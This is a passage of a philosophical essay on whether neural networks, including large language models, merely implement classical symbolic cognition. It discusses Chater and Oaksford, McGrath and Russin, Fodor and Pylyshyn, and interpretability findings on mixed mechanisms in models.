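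Chater and Oaksford's more ambitious example is everyday inference. If Fred walks past the window at nine, he is probably going to buy his newspaper, but not if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging him, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A classical system has to store such exceptions or sort them into categories. The categories are hard to define, because a road accident might distract Fred from buying a paper but not stop him from going to work.

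A network with distributed codes gets some default assumptions without storing rules for them. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes make it predict that gorillas do too, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns of activity. It can also learn that gorillas are an exception. Chater and Oaksford take this as a case where the implementation does something that the cognitive level would otherwise have to do.

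Chater and Oaksford's description of the example is questionable. The patterns represent chimpanzees and gorillas, so by Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 criterion the similarity between them is already a fact about cognition. The network then looks like a small non-classical model of inference rather than an implementation that happens to be helpful. Fodor and Pylyshyn already had a different answer, that nearly any theory can define distances between representations but they have to be the right distances. Chater and Oaksford admit that the connectionist models of the time were at an early stage.

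McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that multiple realizability does not imply that psychologists can ignore brains and networks, although people often draw that conclusion. Multiple realizability is the thesis, held by many philosophers, that the same mental state could occur in brains, computers or alien bodies. It supports the claim that psychological categories are not identical with physical ones.

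Chess can be played with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn is not a physical property. The shape of the pieces teaches nothing about the rules to someone who already knows them, but it can help someone who is trying to work them out by watching a game. The eight pieces in the front row look alike, for example, so they probably all move in the same way. Psychologists are like the person watching the game, because they don't already know the rules of the mind.

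McGrath and Russin also find two meanings of "implementation" in the debate. In the strict sense, a system implements a procedure only if it carries out every step of a complete specification, so studying the system teaches us little that is new. In the loose sense, a language model might implement "syntax" or "compositionality", which theorists have only partly worked out. Such a model could show which syntactic operations account for its performance, or how many of them a learner can acquire from data. McGrath and Russin think Fodor and Pylyshyn classify networks as implementations in the loose sense, then dismiss them as if they were implementations in the strict sense.

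Fodor and Pylyshyn would grant part of this. They say in a footnote that networks may have heuristic value by suggesting new ideas about higher levels, but that this is irrelevant to whether the mind is a connectionist system. The footnote keeps their thesis about architecture intact, but it does not justify the advice to psychologists that people have drawn from that thesis. If the vectors in GPT-OSS approximate symbol structures, the differences between the two could help correct a symbolic theory, even one that is right in outline. The second horn is therefore less damaging than it sounds, whatever one concludes about rotation.

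### Several mechanisms in one model

On both horns of the dilemma, a network is one kind of system. Beckmann and Queloz instead describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general procedures such as rotation. They count rotation as a form of understanding because it unifies many facts under one principle. The mechanisms often run in parallel on the same problem. When a Claude model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Othello-GPT combines its stored board with local rules for particular squares and with neurons that track how late in the game it is. When few moves remain, it seems to rely less on the stored board.

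One analysis they cite separates some of these mechanisms by measuring how much the model's errors increase when its weights change slightly. Some weights matter for many inputs and others for only a few. Removing the weights that matter for few inputs reduced the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

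In a model like this, we have to apply the dilemma to each mechanism separately, and the answers may differ within a single task. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but that other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. Given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, a model is less likely to conclude that some apples are institutions than to accept an equally valid argument about apples and fruit.

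A classicist can accept the mixture. Fodor and Pylyshyn call overt behaviour "par excellence an interaction effect", in which symbol manipulation is only one of the causes. They could assign the logical circuit to the model's competence and the influence of content to its performance. For that division to be more than a choice of words, the circuit would have to work on constituents and, once researchers had removed the mechanisms that respond to content, handle absurd premises as accurately as sensible ones.
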